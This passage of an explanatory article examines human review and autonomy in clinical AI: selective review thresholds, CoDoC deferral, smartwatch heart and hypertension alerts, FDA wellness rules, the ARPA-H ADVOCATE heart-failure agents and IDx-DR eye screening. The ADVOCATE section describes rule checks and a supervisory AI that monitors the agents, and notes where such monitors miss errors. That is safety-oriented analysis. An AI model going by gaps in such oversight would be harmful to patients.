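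Another objection is that a better diagnosis may not lead to better health. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the JAMA essay, cites the randomized trial at Penda, where the notes improved but treatment failures didn't measurably fall. Before AI replaces either clinicians or teams of clinicians and AI, Ranji wants comparisons that measure patient outcomes.

The study also compared physicians with the AI, and did not test physicians reviewing the AI's answers. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease might still notice that a proposed diagnosis doesn't fit the test results. She might also reject a correct diagnosis because she had never seen a case. The two separate scores are therefore not enough to calculate c and s. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where real patients would interact with MAI-DxO, but researchers would compare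 its assessments with physicians' independent ones, so c and s would still be unknown. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the work will cover triage in emergency department waiting rooms.

### Choosing which cases to review

A hospital doesn't have to choose between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. Under selective review, it sends a case to a clinician if the expected harm avoided exceeds the cost of the review. Let p be the probability that the AI is wrong in this case, H the harm an error does and K the cost of a review. The hospital should send the case if:

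p × c × H − (1 − p) × s × H > K

The first term is the harm the reviewer is expected to prevent, and the second is the harm she is expected to cause.

Suppose an error does 100 units of harm and a review costs 1. The reviewer corrects 60% of wrong recommendations and spoils 2% of right ones. The review threshold is then a 4.8% chance that the AI is wrong. Now suppose the AI makes 1,000 recommendations and sorts them by confidence:

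- 800 high-confidence cases, of which 1% are wrong (8 errors)
- 150 medium-confidence cases, of which 8% are wrong (12 errors)
- 50 low-confidence cases, of which 40% are wrong (20 errors)

The hospital should review the last two groups and leave the first alone.

| Policy | Cases reviewed | Errors remaining | Harm plus cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 35 | 4,520 |
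| Review medium and low confidence | 200 | 24 | 2,616 |

Reviewing everything is the worst policy here, even though the reviewer changes only one right answer in 50 to a wrong one. In the high-confidence group, she would correct about 5 errors and introduce about 16. If she never introduced errors, reviewing everything would be much better than reviewing nothing, but still slightly worse than selective review because it requires more reviews.

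The calculation needs an estimate of p for each case. CoDoC, a method described by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023), instead compares how clinicians and the AI performed on past cases. For each past case, it needs the AI's confidence score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. It finds the ranges of scores in which clinicians did better than the AI, and sends new cases in those ranges to a clinician. For all other cases, the AI's answer stands. This is better than sending every uncertain case to a clinician, because some cases that are hard for the AI are just as hard for people.

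On records from UK breast screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers while missing no more cancers, and it cut clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives for three of five commercial AI systems. These results were calculated from past cases, in which clinicians saw the full mix. Clinicians may behave differently when they receive only the difficult cases.

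A later Swedish trial, MASAI, tested a more cautious arrangement on about 106,000 women. The AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the software also marked suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists using the AI found 29% more cancers than those doing standard double reading, with 44% fewer readings. Because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, the result is better evidence for using AI to direct radiologists' attention than for letting it clear patients by itself.

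Systems that write recommendations can also withhold them. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a study of AI in virtual urgent care. The system wasn't confident enough to make a recommendation in 21% of cases, even though the researchers had selected simple complaints. The article criticizes the study for not discussing what determined that confidence. A clinic would need this information because it has to rely on the system's recommendations in the other 79% of cases.

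### When the model is confidently wrong

Selective review fails when the AI is confident but wrong, because no clinician sees the case. Suppose the hospital in the example starts treating a new kind of patient, and the true error rate in the high-confidence group rises from 1% to 10%. The group now contains 80 errors instead of 8. The hospital reviews the same 200 cases as before and sees nothing different in the review queue, but the number of errors remaining rises from 24 to 96.

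Missing information can have the same effect. Janhonen and colleagues give the example of a discharge algorithm that sends a patient home for physical therapy even though he can't walk on level ground and lives up several flights of stairs. If the record doesn't mention the stairs, the algorithm has no basis for lowering its confidence. A second model given the same record is likely to make the same recommendation.

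As with filters that hide alerts, the main protection is to audit a random sample, here of high-confidence recommendations. A sample of 100 would contain about ten errors after the change, up from one before. A reviewer who catches 60% of them would find about six, enough to raise suspicion. Hospitals can also require review, whatever the confidence score, for certain patients, such as those from groups that were rare in the training data.

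### What effective review requires

Reviewers need time to catch wrong advice, but they can miss it even when they have time. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, more than Penda's officers may have for a whole visit, and they still missed planted errors. Janhonen and colleagues argue that if nobody could assess the factors behind a recommendation in a reasonable time, the system is really making the decision, regardless of how the vendor describes it.

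Independent information probably matters more than review time. If an AI wrongly recommends discharging a patient who lives up a flight of stairs, a clinician who has spoken to the patient can catch the error in seconds, while one who reads only the algorithm's summary could spend an hour and miss it. Reviewers should therefore be able to see the original scan or speak to the patient, and where possible they should record their own view before they see the AI's.

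A reviewer who finds an error must also be able to act on it. AMIA wants people with relevant expertise to have real power over the decision. If a manager questions every rejected recommendation but never an accepted one, an unsure nurse will accept. Hospitals could ask for a brief reason for both accepting and rejecting, at least for high-risk decisions, so that accepting isn't easier.

Hospitals need to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. They can take past cases with known outcomes, plant errors in some of the recommendations and leave the rest correct. About 90 planted errors are enough to estimate a catch rate near 60% to within ten percentage points, and the correct recommendations show how often reviewers override correct advice. Reviewers who know about a test may look harder than usual, so a hospital could also add a few planted errors to the normal queue, provided the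 software stops them before they reach a patient.

These figures matter wherever someone relies on review, including in Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, which reduces review in stages, and under Europe's legal duty of oversight. A count of the errors reviewers report can't replace these figures, because if reviewers find nothing wrong in 500 recommendations, the AI may have made no mistakes or the reviewers may have missed them all.

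## Smartwatch and home-monitoring alerts

A smartwatch sends its alerts to the wearer, who usually feels well, and no clinician sees them first. The watch is an advisory system, but most wearers, unlike the trained people who receive hospital alerts, have little basis for judging whether an alert is right.

### From pulses to a notification

The back of the watch shines light into the skin and measures how much returns. Blood absorbs some of the light, so the signal rises and falls with each heartbeat. The technique is called photoplethysmography (PPG).

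The software checks for atrial fibrillation by measuring the gaps between pulses for about a minute while the wearer is still. In atrial fibrillation, the gaps vary without a pattern. One irregular minute could also come from a few extra beats or a loose strap, so Apple's watch then checks more often and notifies the wearer only if five of six readings within 48 hours are irregular. This rule filters out brief disturbances but can also miss brief episodes of atrial fibrillation. *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) discusses a trial of two smartwatches in patients with a recent stroke. Sensitivity depended largely on how long the episodes lasted and how long patients wore the watch.

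High blood pressure, or hypertension, is harder to see in the pulse. Apple (2025) describes how its hypertension notification works:

1. About every two hours, the watch records 60 seconds of pulse signal, provided the wearer is sitting still.
2. A deep-learning model reduces each recording to a set of features. Apple trained this model without any blood pressure data.
3. A simpler model, trained on recordings paired with readings from home blood pressure cuffs, turns the features into a risk score.
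4. The software discards recordings made during sleep and averages the other scores over 30 days.
5. If the average is above a fixed threshold, the wearer gets a notification.

Someone awake for 16 hours a day could supply up to about 240 readings in each 30-day window. The watch never displays a blood pressure. Its alert encourages the wearer to take cuff readings at home for seven days and then consult a doctor, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*. If people follow that advice, the cuff readings will reveal many of the false alerts before anyone prescribes a drug.

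### The Apple Heart Study

The first large test of watch notifications began in 2017. MacRumors' *Stanford Medicine Publishes Results of Apple Heart Study* (2019) reports that 419,297 people in the United States took part and that 2,161 (0.52%) received an irregular rhythm notification over 117 days of monitoring. The researchers sent ECG patches to people who had been notified.

The paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reports that 450 people returned a usable ECG patch and 34% of them had atrial fibrillation while wearing it. The other 66% may still have had atrial fibrillation when the watch alerted them, because the condition comes and goes and the patch arrived days after the alert. When the watch sent another notification to someone wearing the patch, the ECG showed atrial fibrillation at that moment in 84% of cases.

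Only about a fifth of the people notified returned a usable patch, and this group may have differed from the rest. The researchers sent patches only to people who were notified, so they could not measure how many cases the watch missed. Without a control group, they could not tell whether the notifications improved anyone's health.

### How accurate the hypertension notification is

Apple enrolled 2,229 adults with no diagnosis of hypertension and asked them to wear a watch and measure their blood pressure twice a day for 30 days. Of the 1,863 with enough data, 585 had hypertension, and the software flagged 241 of them, a sensitivity of 41.2%. It did not flag 1,179 of the 1,278 without hypertension, a specificity of 92.3%. Sensitivity was 53.7% for the more severe stage of hypertension and 29.6% for the milder one.

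Apple chose a threshold that favoured specificity. The goals fixed before the trial were 30% sensitivity and 90% specificity, according to a review by PMDA, Japan's medical device regulator, so a feature that missed 70% of cases could have passed. Such a low sensitivity goal can be justified because the watch requires no effort from its wearer and many people with hypertension don't know they have it. Finding four in ten of them is better than finding none, as long as the other six don't take the lack of an alert to mean that they don't have hypertension.

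The FDA cleared the feature for sale without a prescription in September 2025, finding it substantially equivalent to Viz HCM, hospital software that looks for a heart muscle disease in ECGs (FDA, 2025). The difference in users matters more than the word "equivalent" suggests, because clinicians using Viz HCM can weigh its output against the rest of the patient's record, which a watch wearer can't easily do.

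What an alert means depends on how common hypertension is among people like the wearer. University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* (2026) describes an analysis that applied Apple's accuracy figures to a national survey of US adults who did not know of any hypertension. This table gives the chance that a person has it:

| Group | Before using the watch | After an alert | With no alert |
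|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Hispanic | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 36% | 75% | 26% |

MedTech Dive reports that, across all eligible adults, about 69% of people who receive an alert have hypertension, and about 79% of those who receive none do not have it.

### Repeating the test all year

A laboratory test usually happens once, but a watch repeats its test for as long as someone wears it. Suppose a healthy wearer has a 0.5% chance of a false alert each day, and that each day is independent of the others. The chance of a day without a false alert is 0.995, so over a year:

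chance of at least one false alert = 1 − 0.995³⁶⁵ ≈ 84%

A test that is right on 99.5% of days would still alarm most healthy people within a year.

Real readings are not independent, because the causes of error persist. A person with frequent harmless extra beats has them month after month, and someone who wears the strap loosely probably does so every day. Suppose all the false alerts come from a tenth of wearers, each with a 5% chance of one per day. The average is still 1.8 false alerts per wearer per year, but 90% of wearers get none and the others get about 18 a year each.

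Apple's data show this pattern. Specificity was 92.3% in each 30-day window, so if the windows were independent, about 38% of people without hypertension would get at least one false alert over six windows. In a two-year study with six windows, the figure was 13.6% after adjustment. The study included only 187 people without hypertension, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 20%, far below 38%. Most of those who got a false alert got it in the first month.

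Many people who receive false alerts have blood pressure just below the cut-off for hypertension. In the main trial, 53 of the 99 false alerts went to people with "elevated" blood pressure, though they made up only a quarter of participants without hypertension. Apple argues that such alerts can still be useful because these people may benefit from changing their habits. That is reasonable for a first alert, but after several weeks of normal cuff readings, the wearer may ignore the next one, even if her blood pressure has risen by then.

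Persistence also limits how many missed cases the watch will find later, because someone whose pulse signal doesn't reveal their hypertension this month will probably have a similar signal next month. If windows were independent, a 41.2% chance of detection in each would mean that the watch found 96% of people with hypertension after six windows, but the real figure is probably lower. The FDA summary gives long-term figures for specificity but none for sensitivity, so we can't assume that wearing the watch for longer will find the missed cases.

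### False reassurance, worry and unequal accuracy

Based on the national figures, the first window produces about 120 correct alerts and 55 false ones for every 1,000 eligible adults, and leaves about 170 people with hypertension unflagged. A person may also get no alert because the watch collected too little data, as happened for 83 of 1,942 people in the Japanese regulator's table.

The label warns that getting no notification does not rule out hypertension. According to University of Utah Health, the researchers worry that some people will skip a proper cuff measurement despite this warning. Their study was a calculation and did not observe wearers' behavior, but the risk is plausible, especially for people over 60, since about one in three of those who get no alert would have hypertension.

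US guidelines recommend a check only every three to five years for adults under 40 without other risk factors, so a watch could be especially useful to them between checks. But after adjustment for other differences, the watch's sensitivity was 31% lower in people under 60 than in older people, and 33% lower in people with a body mass index of 30 or less than in people with a higher index.

The national analysis seems to have applied the overall sensitivity and specificity to every group, since those values reproduce its results. But specificity was lower in older people. If about a quarter of Apple's participants were over 60, a rough correction lowers the share of correct alerts in that age group from 81% to about 76%.

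Apple reports no clinically meaningful difference by race or skin tone, but the trial could not exclude a large one. Sensitivity was 11% higher in people with lighter skin, with a confidence interval from 16% lower to 47% higher. Only about 227 of the 1,863 people analysed had the two darkest skin types, and only those with hypertension count towards sensitivity.

Evidence on anxiety is thin. USC's *An Apple (Watch) a Day* cites a 2020 case study in which atrial fibrillation notifications led to repeated unnecessary visits to emergency rooms and clinics, but a single case can't show how often this happens. In EQUAL, a 2026 Dutch trial, 5.9% of patients in the smartwatch group visited an emergency department, compared with 8.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Nurses read the smartwatch group's ECGs within a day, so the result is weak evidence about people who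 get an alert at home and have nobody to ask.

### More diagnoses, but better health?

The EQUAL trial included 437 patients aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke. Van Steijn, Blommestijn and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* that doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation within six months in 9.6% of the smartwatch group and 2.3% of the standard-care group. That is one extra diagnosis for every 14 people given a watch. TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* reports that 57% of the cases in the smartwatch group caused no symptoms, while every case in the standard-care group caused symptoms.

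EQUAL is good evidence that watches find more atrial fibrillation. All the patients with a diagnosis started anticoagulants, but the trial was far too small to show whether this helped them. Each group had two major cardiovascular events.

Screening can find atrial fibrillation that would never have caused a stroke. A watch that monitors all day will detect it in some people who have only occasional episodes, and their stroke risk may be lower than that of patients who come to a doctor with symptoms. For people with only occasional episodes, the risk of bleeding from anticoagulants could cancel much of the benefit.

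The American College of Cardiology's *GUARD-AF* (2024) describes a larger trial of a different device, in which 11,905 people aged 70 or over were randomly assigned to wear an ECG patch for 14 days or to receive usual care. Screening did not reduce strokes. The pandemic ended the trial early, which made a modest benefit harder to detect, and two weeks of monitoring may miss what a watch would find in a year.

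The American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) suggests that people aged 65 to 74 may gain more from screening than very old people, because they bleed less on anticoagulants and lose more healthy years to a stroke. Heartline, a US trial of the Apple Watch in people aged 65 and over, was designed to measure outcomes as well as diagnoses. *The Heartline Experience* reports that the trial enrolled 34,244 people and assigned three to the watch group for each one without a watch. The trial's investigators planned to present results in March 2026.

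Other trials still stop at diagnosis. UCSF's *Can AI Boost A-Fib Detection and Diagnose Over Standard Monitoring?* (2026) announces a randomized trial of a home blood pressure monitor that also detects atrial fibrillation. The goal is to diagnose the condition sooner in people with high blood pressure.

The case for hypertension alerts is stronger, because lowering high blood pressure prevents strokes and heart attacks, but wearers benefit only if they follow up on the alert. Suppose half of the people with a correct alert take a week of cuff readings, 70% of those see a doctor, and 60% of those stay on treatment. With a sensitivity of 41%, the feature would then help about 9% of wearers with undiagnosed hypertension. The follow-up rates are invented, but they show why a trial should measure blood pressure a year later instead of counting alerts.

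### Who watches the stream

In EQUAL, patients recorded a 30-second ECG when they had symptoms or their watch reported an irregular pulse. Two trained cardiac nurses reviewed each recording within 24 hours and discussed suspected problems with a cardiologist. If the cardiologist confirmed a problem, the team phoned the patient. Of 37 patients with at least one ECG initially labelled as atrial fibrillation, 20 had it. Without this service, the other 17 might have waited weeks for an answer.

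A delay of up to 24 hours is usually acceptable for starting an anticoagulant, but it is dangerous for someone with chest pain who records an ECG and assumes a nurse is looking at it. A service that isn't staffed at night therefore has to tell patients so, and tell them which symptoms require an emergency call.

The workload also grows quickly. The typical EQUAL patient sent 21 recordings in six months, and the whole smartwatch group sent about 25 a day. A service with 10,000 similar patients would get about 1,150 a day, and reading them at one minute each would take 19 hours. Workloads like this make AI triage attractive, because software ranks incoming data so that staff see the most urgent cases first.

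Cases should be ranked by the expected harm of waiting, because ranking them by the probability of disease can put them in the wrong order. Suppose one patient has a 90% chance of atrial fibrillation, and waiting until morning would do 1 unit of harm if he has it. Another has gained two kilograms in three days, and there is a 10% chance that her heart failure is getting dangerously worse, in which case waiting until morning would do 30 units of harm. The expected harm of waiting is 0.9 units for him and 3 for her, so she should come first.

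If urgent cases keep arriving, alerts at the bottom of a ranked list may never reach a nurse, so each alert needs a maximum waiting time. A patient who stops weighing himself because he is too ill to stand sends no data to rank, so missing readings should also trigger an alert.

The service also has to decide what happens if nobody responds. It could pass an unanswered alert to a second clinician after a set time, then phone the patient. If a nurse and the doctor on call each miss 5% of urgent alerts, and their misses are independent, both will miss one alert in 400. The real figure will probably be higher, because a busy holiday weekend or a failed phone system can affect both of them at once. The alert should therefore stay open until somebody records what they did about it.

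### ADVOCATE and the heart failure agents

ADVOCATE, a programme run by the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), would let an AI agent respond to much of the data itself as well as rank the queue. As mentioned earlier, it is one of the closest plans to level A4. Under ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), a clinician would prescribe the agent to a patient with a chronic heart condition. The agent would read health records and data from wearables, talk to the patient, and call in staff when needed. It would also start and change some prescriptions, including drugs for hypertension, heart failure and atrial fibrillation, without a clinician approving each one.

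The programme is still in development. In September 2026, ARPA-H named the teams and committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of the four-year, $62.7 million programme. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc will build competing agents for patients with heart failure. They must apply for FDA authorization within 24 months of their contracts, or around September 2028. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will test the agents in their health systems. Kaiser plans to run them silently at first and then in randomized trials.

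In Updoc's design, the language model that talks to the patient can't act on its own. A rules system written by clinicians checks every proposed action against approved protocols. This should stop a forbidden dose, but it can't supply information the model failed to collect. If the model never asks about swollen ankles, an unsuitable dose may pass every rule.

Stanford University will build a second AI system to supervise the agents. Its checks use more resources at each stage, starting with a filter for unusual cases, then a set of rules, then an auditing agent that investigates in depth. The auditor will miss errors that look ordinary if it sees only suspicious cases, so it also needs a random sample of the rest, as selective review does.

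ARPA-H argues in its solicitation that more autonomy will probably mean more impact, given the shortage of clinicians. Nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. But the shortage also makes it harder to escalate cases to a person. The safety of an agent that is available at three in the morning depends on the arrangements for reaching someone at that hour, and ARPA-H asks developers for protocols to assign urgent cases to human staff. Silent running can't fully test those arrangements because the agent doesn't contact anyone.

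### A wellness reading or a medical alert

ADVOCATE's agents will need FDA authorization, but many wearables that people already own do not. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January, describes low-risk products that the agency does not intend to examine or hold to medical device requirements. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that the law excludes some of this software from the definition of a device, while FDA exercises enforcement discretion over the rest.

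A wearable that estimates blood pressure can now qualify if it doesn't pierce the skin and its maker intends it only for wellness. It must not replace an authorized device or guide specific medical action, and any values that resemble clinical ones need validation. No fixed standard exists for that validation, and the manufacturer's own tests may be enough.

Six months earlier, the FDA had taken a much stricter view. WHOOP, which sells a fitness band, had launched a feature that gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. The company said the feature was for wellness, not diagnosis. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025) replied that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, regardless of disclaimers. It pointed out that some people were already using the feature to monitor their hypertension. It warned that a falsely low reading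 could reassure someone who needed treatment and lead to a stroke or heart attack.

Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the January guidance departs from that position. WHOOP changed the feature and its labelling, and FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026) ended the dispute in June. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against the modified version, but this is not a finding that the readings are accurate. SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reports that the company trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions and validated it against clinical readings, and that WHOOP said the FDA had never questioned its accuracy.

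Whether a product counts as a wellness product or a medical device now depends mainly on what the maker claims and how it words the output. A wellness product may suggest seeing a professional if a reading is outside the usual range, but it may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. At a town hall on the guidance, FDA staff gave this example of an acceptable message: "Your resting heart rate was high over the past few days." The software may send it when the rate passes 100 beats per minute, a clinical threshold, but may not state that number as the threshold. It also may not use colours or sounds to mark the reading as abnormal.

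Apple had to submit evidence of its feature's accuracy because the feature names hypertension, which makes it a medical device even though it shows no blood pressure. WHOOP's feature can avoid that review, despite showing a blood pressure, as long as it doesn't name hypertension. Yet a user who sees 118 over 76 every morning may be more reassured than one who hasn't had an alert, and the FDA's 2025 warning about falsely low readings also applies to a wellness display. The best argument for the new policy is that a rough estimate may prompt people to take an interest in their blood pressure, and that full device review could keep useful products off the market. Weighing that benefit against the false reassurance would require data on what users do after seeing their readings.

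The Congressional Research Service adds that the guidance does not specifically address AI. A chatbot that comments on a month of wearable readings might be a wellness product or a medical device, depending on what it tells the user.

The guidance is clearer about treatment. A product intended to supply values for treatment decisions, such as drug dosing, is not a wellness product. This matters for agents like ADVOCATE's, which would use data from wearables to adjust blood pressure drugs. But users may share readings from wellness products with their clinicians, and the wellness label can easily get lost once a reading is in the patient's record. The patient should repeat such a reading with a validated cuff before anyone changes a dose because of it.

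## Diabetic eye screening without a specialist

IDx-DR gives a screening diagnosis without a specialist reading the eye images, whereas a smartwatch alert suggests seeing a doctor, who then makes the diagnosis. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system authorized by the FDA in any field of medicine. Digital Diagnostics now sells it as LumineticsCore.

The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The disease can cause blindness, and early treatment works best. Yet fewer than half of people with diabetes in the United States have eye exams as often as recommended. A test during an ordinary clinic visit saves patients a separate appointment.

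### From photograph to result

1. A member of the clinic's staff photographs each eye twice. One picture centres on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision.
2. An image-quality algorithm checks the focus, colour, exposure and field of view within seconds. If the pictures aren't good enough, the operator tries again.
3. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries up to three more times. If those fail too, the output is "insufficient quality".
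4. If the pictures pass, separate detectors search them for signs of retinopathy, including tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines their outputs into a single result, using a fixed threshold.
5. The clinic gets one of two results. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, a positive result comes with an instruction to refer the patient to an eye care professional, and a negative one with an instruction to rescreen in 12 months.

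A positive result means "more than mild" retinopathy, or swelling at the centre of the retina (macular edema). US guidelines recommend yearly checks for milder disease, so the threshold matches the point where a patient's care should change.

### The pivotal trial

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the system on 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites. None of the participants had a known history of retinopathy or symptoms such as persistent blurred vision. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training, so the trial tested the system with the kind of staff who would use it. IDx, the developer, funded the study.

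For the reference standard, certified photographers took stereo pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina. They also used optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that measures retinal thickness. Three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's results. This table covers the 852 people with a complete expert grading, and defines disease from the photographs:

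| Software's output | People with disease | People without disease |
|---|---|---|
| Refer | 173 | 65 |
| Rescreen in 12 months | 25 | 556 |
| Insufficient quality | 10 | 23 |

Among people who got a result, sensitivity was 87.4% and specificity was 89.5%. The usually quoted figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model that also corrects specificity for the extra high-risk patients the researchers recruited partway through.

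An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory, but experts there had graded the same pictures the software analyzed, so disease outside the frame could not count as a miss. The trial's 87% is more realistic. It also compares well with eye doctors' results. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% by the same grading scale.

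Before the trial, the researchers decided that the system would succeed only if it showed with high confidence that its sensitivity was above 75% and its specificity above 77.5%. It passed, with lower confidence bounds of 81.1% and 86.5%. The researchers also set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The estimated sensitivity was above its target, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%.

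Setting limits in advance matters more for an autonomous system because no clinician is there to compensate for poor accuracy. A developer who had already seen the results could call almost any figure good enough, or choose whichever threshold looked best on the trial's patients. To prevent this, an outside company held the locked software during the trial and denied IDx access to it.

### Screening and follow-up

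Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomized 164 patients aged 8 to 21. All 81 in the AI group completed an eye exam, compared with 18 of the 82 patients (22%) who instead got a referral and education about eye exams. The AI group only had to sit for photographs at the diabetes clinic, and that convenience almost certainly contributed to the large gap.

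Of the 25 patients with a positive result, 16 (64%) saw an eye specialist within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the control group, but those patients had no abnormal result to act on. Of all 81 patients in the AI group, 16 followed up a positive result with a specialist. In the control group, 18 of 82 saw one, and none of the 18 turned out to have the disease. The software therefore directed specialist visits towards patients more likely to need them, but did not increase the number of visits.

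However, many of the positive results were probably wrong. Measured against a retina specialist's review of the photographs, the system had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which implies about 10 true positives and 15 false positives. The FDA had not cleared the system for this age group, in which retinopathy is less common than in adults.

A trial in Rwanda, using a different AI system, isolated the effect of an immediate result in 275 patients who had already screened positive. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, report that 51.5% of patients who got the AI's result immediately attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited three to five days for a human reading. Across six studies, including both trials, patients were 1.89 times as likely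 to attend after AI screening (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). That average is of limited use because the studies differed greatly and three of the four non-randomized studies were at serious risk of bias.

Galindez, Wang and colleagues found in *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* that 29.8% of patients in New Orleans with a positive result missed their eye appointment. Suppose 100 people with the disease have usable photographs. The software would refer 87 of them at the pivotal trial's sensitivity, and 61 would see a specialist at the New Orleans attendance rate. The other 26 would miss their appointment after a correct result, twice as many as the 13 the software would fail to detect.

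*Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,745 adults at Johns Hopkins and found that AI screening was associated with more African American patients reaching eye care. The analysis was exploratory, but the finding is encouraging because these patients have historically been less likely to get yearly exams.

The effect of AI screening on blindness is still unknown. A simulation, *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening in preventing vision loss from diabetes*, estimated that 1,535 of every 100,000 patients would lose vision within five years with AI screening, compared with 1,625 with exams by eye care providers. The difference is about one case per 1,100 patients.

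### Unusable photographs

In the pivotal trial, the software rejected the photographs of only 4% of patients, but some clinics do much worse. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) studied 875 patients in Germany. Without dilating the pupils, staff could get no picture of 10.5% of patients, and the software could not analyse 26.1%. When the pictures were good, the software's sensitivity for severe disease was 94.4%, and it graded disease as milder than the ophthalmologists did in only 4.8% of cases.

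Eye drops probably explain much of the difference. In the pivotal trial, 23.6% of patients needed them before the software could give a result. Without drops, roughly 27% would have had no result, close to the German figure. In an American study that Leigh and colleagues reviewed, 35% of images taken without drops were ungradable. Wolf and colleagues had no ungradable images without drops, but their patients were 15 years old on average. Cataracts, which are common in older people, often reduce image quality.

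Other failures come from the software's requirements. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, a 2025 German study, notes that IDx-DR needs two pictures of each eye, which is a problem for patients with only one eye. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review of AI eye screening, describes a study in which the algorithm classified 36% of images as ungradable, compared with only 16% for an ophthalmologist.

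Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 20% of whom have the disease, and gets no result for 260 because their photographs are unusable. If the software is about as accurate as it was in the pivotal trial, it will refer 188 of the other 740 and miss 19 people with the disease. If the clinic also refers everyone without a result, as it should, they will make up more than half of its referrals. If it doesn't, it will overlook about 52 people with the disease, compared with the 19 the software misses.

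### What made autonomy acceptable

The FDA authorized the software only to detect whether a patient has more than mild retinopathy, according to the agency's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces. The label warns clinics not to rely on it for any other disease. That warning is justified, since the software did not flag 6 of the 11 people in the pivotal trial who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma.

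The operating limits also restrict screening to adults who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Someone with blurred vision needs an eye exam whatever the software finds, so screening could only delay the exam.

The software can also return no result if the photographs are unusable. In the trial, 10 of the 33 people with unusable photographs had the disease, which is why the label requires an immediate retest or referral in these cases. This resembles selective review, but it depends on the quality of the photographs rather than confidence in the diagnosis, so a sharp photograph with an ambiguous spot still gets a definite result.

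Finally, the result alone does not start treatment. A positive result sends the patient to a specialist, who can correct it, and the FDA regarded a false positive as a minor harm because yearly eye exams are already the standard of care. The software also refers patients to a clinician when it declines to give a result, so only negative results stand without a clinician's review.

### False negatives that no clinician sees

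In the trial, 25 of the 581 people with a negative result (4.3%) had more than mild retinopathy. Most of them had moderate disease, and the software flagged everyone with more advanced retinopathy. But when OCT scans were included, it missed 4 of the 51 people with sight-threatening disease. In ordinary use, such a patient would be told to return in a year, and nobody would have a reason to check the result before then.

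The FDA's summary gives two reasons for accepting this risk. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so later screenings offer more chances to find it, and patients should still see an eye specialist every year. The second reason is weak. Many people skip those exams, which is largely why the software exists, and a negative result may make them less likely to go.

The first reason is better but also has limits. In a separate test, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, and the software gave the same result every time for 23 of them. This consistency suggests that repeating the test soon after a wrong result would often produce the same wrong result. Screening a year later helps mainly because the disease may have become easier to see.

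A clinic could ask specialists to read a random sample of the photographs that the software graded negative. This would catch lesions that the software missed, but not disease that the photographs don't show, so some of the patients in the sample also need an OCT scan or a full eye exam. At the trial's error rate, about 13 of every 300 patients with negative results would have the disease.

### Normal chest X-rays

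ChestLink, software for radiology departments, also makes final decisions only on negatives. Its developer, Oxipit, says it reports on chest X-rays when it is highly certain they show no abnormalities, and leaves the rest to radiologists. The company estimates that this could automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting.

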